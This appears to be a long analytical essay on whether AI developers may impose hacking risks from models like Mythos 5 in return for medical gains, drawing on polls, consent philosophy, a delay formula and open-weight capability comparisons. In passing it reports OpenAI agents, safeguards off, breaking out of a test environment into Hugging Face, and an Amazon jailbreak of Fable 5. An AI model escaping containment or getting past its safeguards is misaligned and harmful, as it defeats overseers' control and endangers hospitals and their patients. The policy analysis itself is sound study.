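There seems to be no published poll on whether people would accept models that can hack in return for better medicine. The closest are two surveys in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, on the impact people expect AI to have on various areas of life over the next ten years. In February and March, 57 percent of 1,330 adults expected a positive impact on medical research and 16 percent a negative one. In June and July, 6 percent of 1,320 adults expected a positive impact on personal privacy and data security, and 69 percent a negative one. Most respondents answered both surveys.

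In the spring survey, only 17 percent expected AI's overall impact on the United States to be positive. So at least 40 percent expected AI to help medical research but did not expect it to be good for the country overall. These people already accept the first step of the reply, that AI brings medical benefits, but they aren't persuaded that AI as a whole is worth having.

People do want the medical benefits. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and asked them to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases was the most common choice, picked by 48 percent. The company has an interest in that result, and it used a commercial online panel, which can miss people who don't join such panels. But the Annenberg figures also suggest that people want these benefits.

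In some polls, people weigh all of AI's benefits against all its risks, and their answers depend heavily on the wording. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57 percent said the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34 percent said the opposite. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 people in which 35 percent agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37 percent disagreed and 27 percent chose to do neither. Some of the NBC majority may have been people with no firm view who had to pick a side. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports a poll in which respondents chose between AI's potential to improve their lives (43 percent) and risks such as job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data (49 percent). Those risks include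 something like hacking, but a person could choose them only because they feared losing their job.

A useful poll on this question would have to tell people that the same model might both speed up drug discovery and help criminals shut down hospitals, then ask whether companies should be allowed to build it. It would probably also have to ask separately about keeping the model on the developer's computers and publishing its weights, since many people might accept one but not the other.

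Even that poll could not establish everyone's consent. If 70 percent said yes, they would have agreed to the risk for themselves, but they can't agree for the other 30 percent, and a patient who answered "no" would have refused. There is still good reason to hold the poll, because a government can learn from it what most people want.

### Using AI, and voting

More than a billion people use AI, and a defender of the developers might see this as a kind of agreement to the risks. Drivers accept some of the risks of driving, so perhaps AI users accept the risks of AI.

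This works badly for hacking, because a hospital's patients can be victims without ever using AI. Users don't control the risk either, since cancelling a subscription doesn't protect them from what other people, or the models themselves, do with the hacking skill. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He argued that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not agree to the captain's authority by staying aboard if his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Patients, similarly, can escape the risk of a hospital being hacked only by avoiding every hospital that uses computers.

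Using AI doesn't show that a person thinks the risk is acceptable. In the Annenberg survey, 69 percent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for privacy and data security, as did 68 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that rich countries with many daily users also tend to be more fearful about the future. People may use a tool they distrust because their colleagues use it, or because it's useful and their own refusal would change nothing.

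Voting is a better candidate, because it can bind people who disagree. If a town votes to add fluoride to its tap water, the decision applies to everyone who drinks it, including those who voted against it. Most people accept this as fair if the losers had a vote and can try again later. Such a vote can also block a proposal, as when voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoride in 2013.

No country has held a vote like that on models that can hack. Americans vote for candidates who hold views on dozens of subjects, and few choose a candidate based on this one. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. We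 can therefore learn very little from an election result about what risks such voters accept. People abroad who share the risk, such as the staff and patients of a hospital in Portugal, have no vote in the country where the models are built.

### Risks people choose and risks others choose for them

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked instead at which risks people accept in practice. He estimated how many deaths various activities caused per hour of exposure, and compared this with the benefits in money. Some activities were voluntary, such as skiing, and others were not, such as living with an electricity supply. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk for a similar benefit when they choose the risk themselves.

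If that were exactly right, someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from a hobby would accept only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance from something imposed on them that brought the same benefit. This would be a simple answer to anyone who says AI attacks kill fewer people than skiing.

But Starr's method assumes that people have accepted whatever risks they live with. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* A family may live beside a dangerous factory because it doesn't know about the danger, can't afford to move or has no power over the factory. So Fischhoff's team asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk and benefit, and to say how safe each ought to be.

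The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had accepted them. They tolerated more risk from things they considered beneficial, as Starr had claimed. They also tolerated more risk when it was voluntary, but their tolerance also depended on whether people could control the risk, whether it was familiar and how well they understood it. The same researchers later suggested that much of the apparent dislike of imposed risks came from other features these risks tend to share, such as being unfair or able to kill many people at once. Seventy-six members of one civic group can't represent a country, but the criticism of Starr's assumption doesn't depend on the sample.

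Starr's assumption would make the developers' case too easy, because it implies that society has accepted Mythos 5 by not banning it. If Fischhoff's group is right, the lack of a ban may mean only that people didn't know about the model or couldn't stop it.

The 1978 findings also help explain why people may fear AI hacking more than its death toll would predict. If AI doubled ransomware attacks on American hospitals, the earlier estimate implies 7 to 11 more deaths a year among Medicare patients. Medicare covers tens of millions of people, so the average added risk is well under one in a million. But the risk is new and poorly understood, patients can't control it, and an attack could affect a whole region at once. The risk is also concentrated among patients already in a hospital when an attack begins. For them it is about one in a hundred, so those who worry about it are not miscalculating.

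### The trouble with asking everyone

Read strictly, the objection would forbid anyone from imposing any risk without the agreement of everyone exposed to it. That rule would forbid driving, because a driver puts every pedestrian on her route at a small risk of death. She can't ask them all, and even if she could, a single refusal would be enough to stop her. The rule would also forbid ambulances, and perhaps software updates, since a faulty update can stop a hospital's computers.

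Allowing all small risks doesn't solve the problem either. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson worked on this problem in *Imposing Risks* (1985) and later in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). A man who plays Russian roulette with a revolver pointed at his sleeping neighbour does wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. Thomson doubted that people have a general right not to be put at risk, which would explain why this is wrong. One difficulty is saying how large a risk must be to violate such a right. One chance in six is clearly too much and the risk from a careful driver clearly isn't, but no obvious line separates them.

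The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. The exposure is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This explains the difference between the driver and the man with the revolver. The pedestrian is at risk from cars but also takes buses, buys food that came by lorry and may need an ambulance, while the sleeping neighbour gets nothing from the roulette. Drivers also have to pass a test and obey speed limits.

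Hansson's condition is stricter than adding up gains and losses. Take an invented country of 10 million people where a new model leads to drugs that save 50 lives a year, while attacks using the model kill 10. The total is 40 lives better. Suppose 500,000 of these people depend on poorly protected hospitals. They might fare in two quite different ways:

| | Everyone shares benefit and risk equally | The 500,000 bear all the risk and can't get the drugs |
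|---|---|---|
| Lives saved in the country | 50 | 50 |
| Lives lost in the country | 10 | 10 |
| Each of the 500,000: yearly chance of being saved | 5 in a million | 0 |
| Each of the 500,000: yearly chance of being killed | 1 in a million | 20 in a million |

When everyone shares the risk equally, each person is more likely to survive with the model than without it, so each has a reason to accept it. When the 500,000 bear all the risk, they have no such reason, although the totals are the same. The country is still 40 lives better off, but that gain goes to other people.

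Another American philosopher, T. M. Scanlon, asks which rules nobody could reasonably reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a man called Jones trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers, and their small losses can't be added together to outweigh his.

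Scanlon's view affects which benefits can justify a risk to bystanders. On this view, saving millions of people a few minutes each on their emails would not justify leaving one patient without an urgent blood test. But a person dying of lung scarring, unlike a football fan, stands to lose as much as the patient in the attacked hospital. So the reply is right to emphasise medicine, and it would be much weaker if the models offered only convenience. Developers can't justify every use of a model by pointing to future drugs.

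Some philosophers object that Scanlon's approach can't handle risk. Any common activity will almost certainly kill somebody in a large enough population, and that person seems to have a complaint as serious as Jones's. Scanlon answered that a low probability doesn't make the complaint less serious but does affect how much care others must take, since people could hardly live if they avoided every activity that might kill someone. Others, such as Johann Frick, judge a rule by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky, and would readily accept the equal arrangement in the table. Neither approach justifies leaving the risk with the 500,000 just because the total result is good.

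By these standards, the present arrangement is doubtful. The patients most exposed to AI hacking are in badly protected hospitals today, while most of the new drugs, if they come, will reach patients in the 2030s. An 80-year-old with a broken hip may face the risk without receiving the benefit. One reply is that she has already benefited from medicines that earlier patients took risks to test, and that a system can be fair even when one generation takes risks that benefit another. That has some force, but many of those earlier patients volunteered for their trials.

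### The defence that it was a side effect

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, so someone could defend the company by saying the skill was only a side effect. That could mean the company didn't expect the skill, or that it expected the skill but didn't want the harm.

The first meaning excuses people who didn't know about a danger, but only until they learn of it. Suppose a factory's waste poisons a village well. In the first year, the manager may honestly say he didn't know the waste could reach the water. He can't say that if he keeps dumping it the next year. By Jack Clark's account, Anthropic expected the hacking skill before it built the model, and every developer has known since April 2026 that strong general-purpose models can write exploits.

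The second meaning has a long history in moral philosophy as the *doctrine of double effect*. Thomas Aquinas used an early form of it in the thirteenth century to explain why a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. In its usual modern form, someone may do a thing with both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect, even if they foresee the bad one.
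3. The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve the pain, knowing that it might shorten the patient's life, but she may not give a fatal dose as a way to end the pain.

Training a general-purpose model meets the first three conditions fairly easily. Training a model isn't wrong in itself, Anthropic doesn't want anyone to attack hospitals, and no drug depends on such an attack. Foreseeing the harm doesn't defeat this defence, because the doctrine was made for harms that people foresee. But it does weaken the defence, which then depends entirely on the fourth condition, that the benefits are large enough, and the two sides already disagree about that.

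Michael Walzer, who writes about the ethics of war, thought the doctrine was too lenient. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he added that a soldier who foresees civilian deaths must also try to reduce them, even if that requires some sacrifice from him. By this standard, it would count in Anthropic's favour that it gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public. It would count against OpenAI that it ran tens of thousands of agents, with their safeguards off, in an environment they could break out of. Anthropic's own faulty tests would count against Anthropic in the same way.

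The developers' intentions have also changed since April. OpenAI tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work, and Anthropic sells products that depend on finding flaws. A company that improves a skill and charges for it can't call the skill a side effect. It can still truthfully say that it doesn't intend the crimes and that a criminal who uses the model bears most of the blame. But the point about blame doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, where no criminal was using the model.

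Some philosophers reject the doctrine altogether. Thomson and Scanlon argued that whether an act is permissible doesn't generally depend on the intention behind it, though intention may affect how we judge the person. A patient who dies because the laboratory's computers are down loses just as much whatever the developer intended. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the side-effect defence may show that Anthropic is a better company than one that set out to build a weapon, but it doesn't make the risk any easier to justify.

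### Nobody asked for electricity either

Defenders of AI sometimes reply that nobody asked for electricity, and that society would have lost a great deal by waiting for a request. They are right that a new technology doesn't need a request, since few people can ask for something they haven't imagined.

The reply is incomplete as history, though, because once people knew what electricity was, they did ask for some things and refuse others. In October 1889 a telegraph worker named John Feeks was electrocuted among Manhattan's overhead wires while a crowd watched. The public was furious, and the city had dangerous wires cut down. In the 1930s many American farmers who had no electricity formed cooperatives and borrowed government money to get it. People could see the wires, complain to an authority with power over the wires, and choose whether to join the local supply.

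People who object to AI hacking are better understood as demanding that kind of say than as complaining that nobody asked for the technology in advance. Electricity also differs in how its dangers spread. A bad wire can kill someone near it, and a city can take it down, whereas an exploit can reach any connected computer that has the flaw, including a hospital's, without anyone first installing something nearby.

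### What could stand in for consent

Nobody can ask everyone for consent, so a fair arrangement has to give people some of what consent would have given them. Someone who can refuse a risk can bargain for a share of the benefits, insist on payment for losses, or change their mind later.

A share of the benefits may not be enough by itself. In the invented country, giving the 500,000 people the new drugs on the same terms as everyone else would raise their chance of being saved to 5 in a million a year, but their chance of being killed would still be 20 in a million. They would be more likely to be saved than killed only if deaths among them also fell from ten a year to two. Money for safer hospital equipment would therefore help them more than a discount on medicine.

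Compensation after an attack can replace stolen money or computers, but it can't compensate a patient who died, and victims may never learn whether the attackers used an AI model, let alone whose. Liability law therefore leaves gaps. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out another in 1974. If people may do anything they like to others as long as they pay afterwards, everyone lives in fear, including those who are never harmed and so are never compensated. Paying for protection beforehand avoids most of these difficulties. Anthropic's $35 million fund for securing open-source software is a small example, though the company chose the amount and purpose without involving the people at risk.

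A public decision would give the people who bear the risk a say. It wouldn't have to be a referendum, but whoever decides would need the power to say no, and would need to hear from those people as well as from those who expect to benefit. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 percent who trusted independent experts. Only 20 percent trusted the federal government, so a decision by officials alone might not satisfy many people either. Even people who used AI daily at work and at home, who trusted the companies more, were about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved.

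The power to reverse the decision matters most while the evidence is this thin. A public that isn't sure about a model can allow it for a year, see how many attacks and drug candidates result, and then decide again. This is possible only while the developer keeps the weights private. The American government's order of June 2026 interrupted access to Mythos and Fable, but no order could interrupt access to a model people have already downloaded. So agreeing to publish the weights of a model like Mythos 5 means permanently accepting the risk on behalf of everyone whose computer it could break into.

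## Weighing delay and refusal against the harm they would prevent

Anthropic could have decided never to train Mythos 5. Once it had trained the model, it could have released it to everyone at once, held it back for some months while building better safeguards, or deleted it. Choosing sensibly between these options requires working out how each would affect patients and the people attackers might harm.

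### Comparing what each choice changes

The decision whether to release a model should turn on the benefits and harms that depend on its release, not on everything AI has done for medicine and for hackers. Rentosertib isn't a benefit of releasing Mythos 5, because Insilico designed the drug years earlier with specialised systems, and it will succeed or fail whatever Anthropic does with the model. The break-ins of September 2025 aren't a harm of releasing Mythos 5 either, since the spies managed them with a weaker model.

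The relevant benefits of a new model are the medical work it would do better than older models and the flaws it would help defenders find sooner, or find at all. The relevant harms are the attacks that would fail or never start without it.

Delay and refusal also prevent different harms. Delaying a public release stops customers from misusing the model in the meantime. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were running in OpenAI's own tests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how developers deploy and contain their models, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release. To prevent an accident like this, a developer has to contain the model better or not build it.

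### A rule for delay

Delaying a release by *d* months is worth it if:

α*H* > (*sB* + *V*)*d*

- *H* is the harm the delay would prevent if nobody else supplied the same capability.
- α (alpha) is the share of that harm, from 0 to 1, that others would not cause anyway.
- *B* is the health gain that AI brings each month.
- *s* is the share of *B* that needs this particular model.
- *V* is what the model is worth to defenders each month.

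Comparing the harm that delay and refusal cause with the harm they would prevent requires a common unit, such as life-years. One life-year is one person living one year longer. Financial damage can be included too. American government agencies value a life at $10 million or more when they set safety rules, so $1 billion of damage would count as at most 100 deaths.

The numbers in this example are invented. AI brings 1,000 life-years of better health a month, 30 percent of which depends on the new model. Defenders' use of the model adds another 200 life-years a month. A six-month delay therefore loses (0.3 × 1,000 + 200) × 6 = 3,000 life-years. If *H* is 10,000 life-years, the delay is worth it when α is above 0.3, meaning that more than 30 percent of the harm would not have happened without this developer.

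| Change to the example | Cost of the delay | Delay is worth it if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| *s* = 0.1 | 1,800 | 0.18 |
| *s* = 0.9 | 6,600 | 0.66 |
| *B* = 2,000 | 4,800 | 0.48 |
| *V* = 0 | 1,800 | 0.18 |
| *V* = 400 | 4,200 | 0.42 |
| *d* = 12, with the same *H* | 6,000 | 0.60 |
| *H* = 1,000 | 3,000 | Never worth it |
| *H* = 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.03 |

*H* is the number we know least about. Reasonable estimates of it could differ by a factor of a hundred, which affects the result more than any plausible change in the other terms. If *H* is below 3,000, the delay is not justified whatever α is. At 100,000, it is justified unless almost all the harm would have happened anyway. Between those values, the answer depends on α.

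The example's *H* of 10,000 life-years is high compared with the harm recorded so far. If each victim loses ten years of life, it equals 1,000 deaths, while ransomware in American hospitals caused an estimated 42 to 67 deaths in six years. So anyone who uses a figure like 10,000 is predicting attacks much worse than those on record.

*H* also depends on how the developer releases the model. Fable 5 came with classifiers that stopped nearly all hacking requests, so delaying its release would have prevented much less harm than delaying a release without classifiers or with published weights. One could conclude from the same formula that Anthropic was right to offer Fable 5 to the public and would have been wrong to publish its weights.

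Vetted access reduces the benefits lost to delay. If selected biologists and defenders who accounted for 80 percent of the model's benefits could use it during the delay, society would lose 600 life-years instead of 3,000, and the delay would be worth it for any α above 0.06. In 2026 Anthropic gave defenders early access but kept biologists waiting eleven weeks, so it protected more of *V* than of *sB*.

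### When to stop waiting

A developer doesn't have to fix the length of a delay in advance. Suppose the first month of work on safeguards would prevent 4,000 life-years of harm, the second 2,000, the third 1,000 and the fourth 500, while each month of waiting loses 500. If α is 1, the first three months are worth it and the fourth breaks even. If α is 0.5, the third month only breaks even. Judging the four months together would hide this, because the first month prevents enough harm to outweigh the losses from several months that prevent none.

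A decision never to build the model should rest on the harm and benefit in a typical month. If the 10,000 life-years of harm in the first example were spread over the six months, they would come to about 1,700 a month, against benefits of 500. Refusing permanently would be right if those rates lasted and nobody else built such a model. But the rates are unlikely to last, because repairs and safeguards should reduce the harm, and the benefits should grow as the drug candidates of 2026 start to reach patients. So someone can consistently support a six-month delay and oppose a permanent ban. A ban would be justified only if the harm stayed above the benefits for decades, or if there were a real chance of a disaster bad enough to outweigh them.

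### How far behind open-weight models are

α depends largely on how soon attackers could get the same skill somewhere else. Open-weight models are the best guide to this.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. A full-length attempt on one network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

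AISI described the gap as preparation time for defenders. It also warned that these results could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The first evidence on that question suggested they were still far off. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, the set of 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

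Kimi K3 came closer in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. It finished one attempt in ten and reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying either kind of attack. The closed models had their safeguards switched off for the comparison, so the public could not have got the same results from them. UK AISI and CAISI also called their findings preliminary, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

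Moonshot announced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 24. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without this filtering. Filtering lowered the score by only about a tenth, and the filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a very large model with and without filtering.

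AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the number of complete takeovers:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
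| Small company with basic security, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Better-protected version, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it and never refused. Each successful Kimi run cost around $42.

With so few attempts, the tests could have missed a small difference between the two models. No defenders were watching the networks, and AISI did not test exploit writing, which had been Kimi K3's main weakness. An attacker who needs a new exploit might therefore still do better with a Mythos model, but an attacker who wants to get into the small hospital probably doesn't need one.

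Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. In April, Jack Clark expected Chinese open-weight models to have Mythos-like abilities within a year and a half. For attacks on networks like these, they got there seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. On this evidence, open-weight models are more likely to match GPT-6.2 Astra's skill in 2027 than in 2028.

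These dates give a rough value for α. Suppose Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from everyone for six months from June 9, and that releasing it without safeguards would have done equal harm in each month. By late October attackers could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, so the delay would have prevented only the first four and a half months of harm, and α would be 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. If the harm had instead grown steadily from zero as criminals learned to use the model, more of it would have come late, and α would be 0.75 × 0.75, about 0.56. Both figures are above the 0.3 in the example. But the last six weeks of the delay would have prevented no harm, and neither would a seventh or eighth month.

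This estimate assumes that criminals would switch to Kimi as soon as they could, which makes α too low if they are slow to change tools. It also leaves out other closed models, which makes α too high. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, so anyone who could get past its safeguards had less need of Anthropic's model.

### Whether others will build it anyway

The claim that others will build it anyway has been a good forecast, but it is a weaker reason for a developer to go ahead. Logan Graham of Anthropic said in April that rivals would have similar models within six to eighteen months, and that estimate now looks cautious.

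If rivals' models would cause the harm anyway, they would probably bring much of the benefit too. Suppose a rival's model would cause 80 percent of the harm in the example and also bring 80 percent of the medical and defensive gains. A six-month delay by one company would then prevent only 2,000 life-years of harm, but it would forgo only 600 life-years of benefit. The ratio is the same as before, so delay is still as justified, though less is at stake. Rivals are a reason to release only if they would replace more of the harm than of the benefits. That could happen, because a criminal may be willing to use a downloaded Chinese model that a hospital's lawyers would not approve.

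Developers who each follow this argument can also produce a result that they would not choose together. Three companies might have equally capable models, any one of which would be enough to cause the full 10,000 life-years of harm. Each company correctly reasons that the other two will release theirs, so its own α is zero, and it releases too. The full harm then occurs. If all three waited together, α would be 1. Patients and defenders would lose the full 3,000 life-years, because they would have no rival's model to use, but the joint delay would still save 7,000 overall.

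The excuse is weakest for whoever publishes the weights first. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Kimi K3.1 Pro meets that standard, since Mythos 5 already existed and GPT-6.2 Astra is better. But most attackers could not use Mythos 5 without its safeguards. If no other open-weight model was about to reach the same level, Moonshot's release gave attackers more new capability than a comparison with closed models suggests.

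Followers do make choices about what they build and release. Moonshot decided to filter its data, and Z.ai decided to delay publishing the weights of its next model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the risk of hacking. A forecast that assumes such companies will certainly publish everything they can build will make α too low.

Leading developers may also speed up their followers. A company that shows something is possible helps others decide where to invest. Followers can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may have caused the gap on ExploitBench. If closed models answer programming questions but block requests for exploits, a follower trained on their answers could learn to program without learning to write exploits.

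If followers depend on leaders, a delay does more good than the estimate above allows. Suppose each month that Anthropic waited had also held Moonshot back by half a month. A six-month delay would then have moved the arrival of Kimi K3.1 Pro from four and a half months after June 9 to seven and a half. That would have been too late to undo any of the delay's benefit, and α would have been 1 on that account.

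The steady gap between open and closed models could mean that followers are copying leaders, or that both are improving at the same speed with similar chips and published research. Mythos Preview counts slightly against copying, because Anthropic kept it from the public and an open-weight model from Moonshot still reached a similar level within seven months. But Moonshot could have learned from GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, which the public could use. Nobody outside these companies knows how much a pause by the leaders would slow the rest.

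### Longer lives and the risk of extinction

Economists and philosophers have studied a larger version of this trade-off, in which AI might cure most diseases or kill everyone. The answer in their models depends heavily on which benefits one counts, though the models don't cover hacking.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a small risk of extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how much extra income improves people's lives as they get richer. For someone who already has enough to eat and a warm house, a tenfold rise in income may improve life only a little, while extinction would end it. If wellbeing rises this slowly with income, people should accept very little risk for the sake of growth.

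The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as saying that cutting mortality in half raises it from 4 percent to "25 percent or even more". In a simplified example with invented numbers, a person's future is worth 100 now and wealth could raise that to 104 at most. The person should accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 100 ÷ 104, or about 4 percent. If AI also lengthened life enough to add another 30 percent, the future would be worth about 135, and the acceptable risk would be 1 − 100 ÷ 135, or about 26 percent.

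Adding the option of a pause can change the best policy. Houlden (2024), a summary and extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*, allows for safety to improve during a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts far higher risks. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people, to a dangerous operation for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing and kept everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Where *x* is the risk that the AI kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy if:

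(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97 percent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

In Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Little or no delay is best when safety work makes very fast progress, because a short wait is then enough, and also when it makes hardly any, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress falls between these extremes. The same reasoning applies to safeguards against hacking. If a month of work on a classifier would fix most of its faults, a developer should do that work and then release the model.

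*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's. It finds that even if AI raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, society should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if that risk were below 0.28 percent. Bostrom's limit is nearly 350 times higher, probably in large part because the benefit of AI in his model is much longer lives rather than much richer ones.

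Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only people who are already alive. In replies to readers on the discussion site LessWrong, he declined to argue that this is the correct view. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now living, and the acceptable risk is much lower. The assumption matters less for hacking, because ransomware in a hospital can kill patients but does not threaten human survival.

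The case for accepting the risk from hacking also depends heavily on the size of the medical gain. Nobody expects Mythos 5 to give people 1,400 years of life. If it and its successors added a single day to the average life, Bostrom's formula would allow each person an extra risk of early death of about 1 in 14,600. Doubling today's ransomware attacks on American hospitals would add a risk of less than 1 in 25,000 over 40 years, so one extra day of life each would outweigh the deaths from attacks like the known ones. This compares the whole gain from a series of models with the whole harm, so it can't settle whether to delay one of them by six months. But it does mean the case for refusing such models altogether has to rest on attacks much worse than those known so far.

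### What the sum leaves out

Much worse attacks are possible, and *H* is a poor measure of them. Because *H* is an average, it is the same for a certain loss of 10,000 life-years as for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10 million. A country can recover from losing 10,000 life-years, but it might not recover from losing 10 million, which might mean that hospitals, power and water had failed across a continent. Many people would reasonably give up more to avoid such a disaster than the average suggests.

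No one can estimate the chance of such a disaster precisely either. With α at 0.5, a six-month delay in the example is worth it if the release has more than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of causing the 10-million loss. Two careful experts who agree about everything else might put that chance at 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000. The first would delay the release and the second would not, and no test on a simulated network could show which estimate was right.

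A sum of life-years also leaves out who gains and who loses them. Anyone who thinks people deserve extra protection from risks they did not agree to would give those people's losses more weight.

Defenders don't share *V* equally either. After the American order of June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski recommended that other countries keep open-weight models as a hedge, because no foreign government can switch them off. That makes published weights more valuable to a hospital in Portugal than to one in Ohio.

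The same permanence makes publishing the weights risky. Suppose, with invented numbers again, there is an 80 percent chance that publishing a model's weights would save 2,000 life-years on balance and a 20 percent chance that it would lose 6,000. Publishing at once would then save an average of 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 6,000, or 400 life-years. Now suppose the developer could find out which was true by waiting six months, and the delay would lose 300 life-years. It would then publish only in the good case, and the average gain would be 0.8 × 2,000 − 300, or 1,300. Waiting is better, even though publishing at once would probably do good.

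Delaying release is less necessary when a model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can still withdraw it. It is already too late to delay the publication of weights with the skill of Mythos 5, because anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has that level of skill, since November.

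## What governments can demand, and what each demand costs

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models three days after their launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Governments can also make milder demands, a few of which would have had a better chance of preventing that summer's worst attack.

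### The order of June 12

The order surprised people partly because the government had just chosen a voluntary approach. On June 2, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that invites developers to let officials test their strongest models before release. It states that nothing in that part of the text authorises mandatory licensing.

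Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. It had tried to keep the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, and the government had responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to the list that officials had approved for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

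Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

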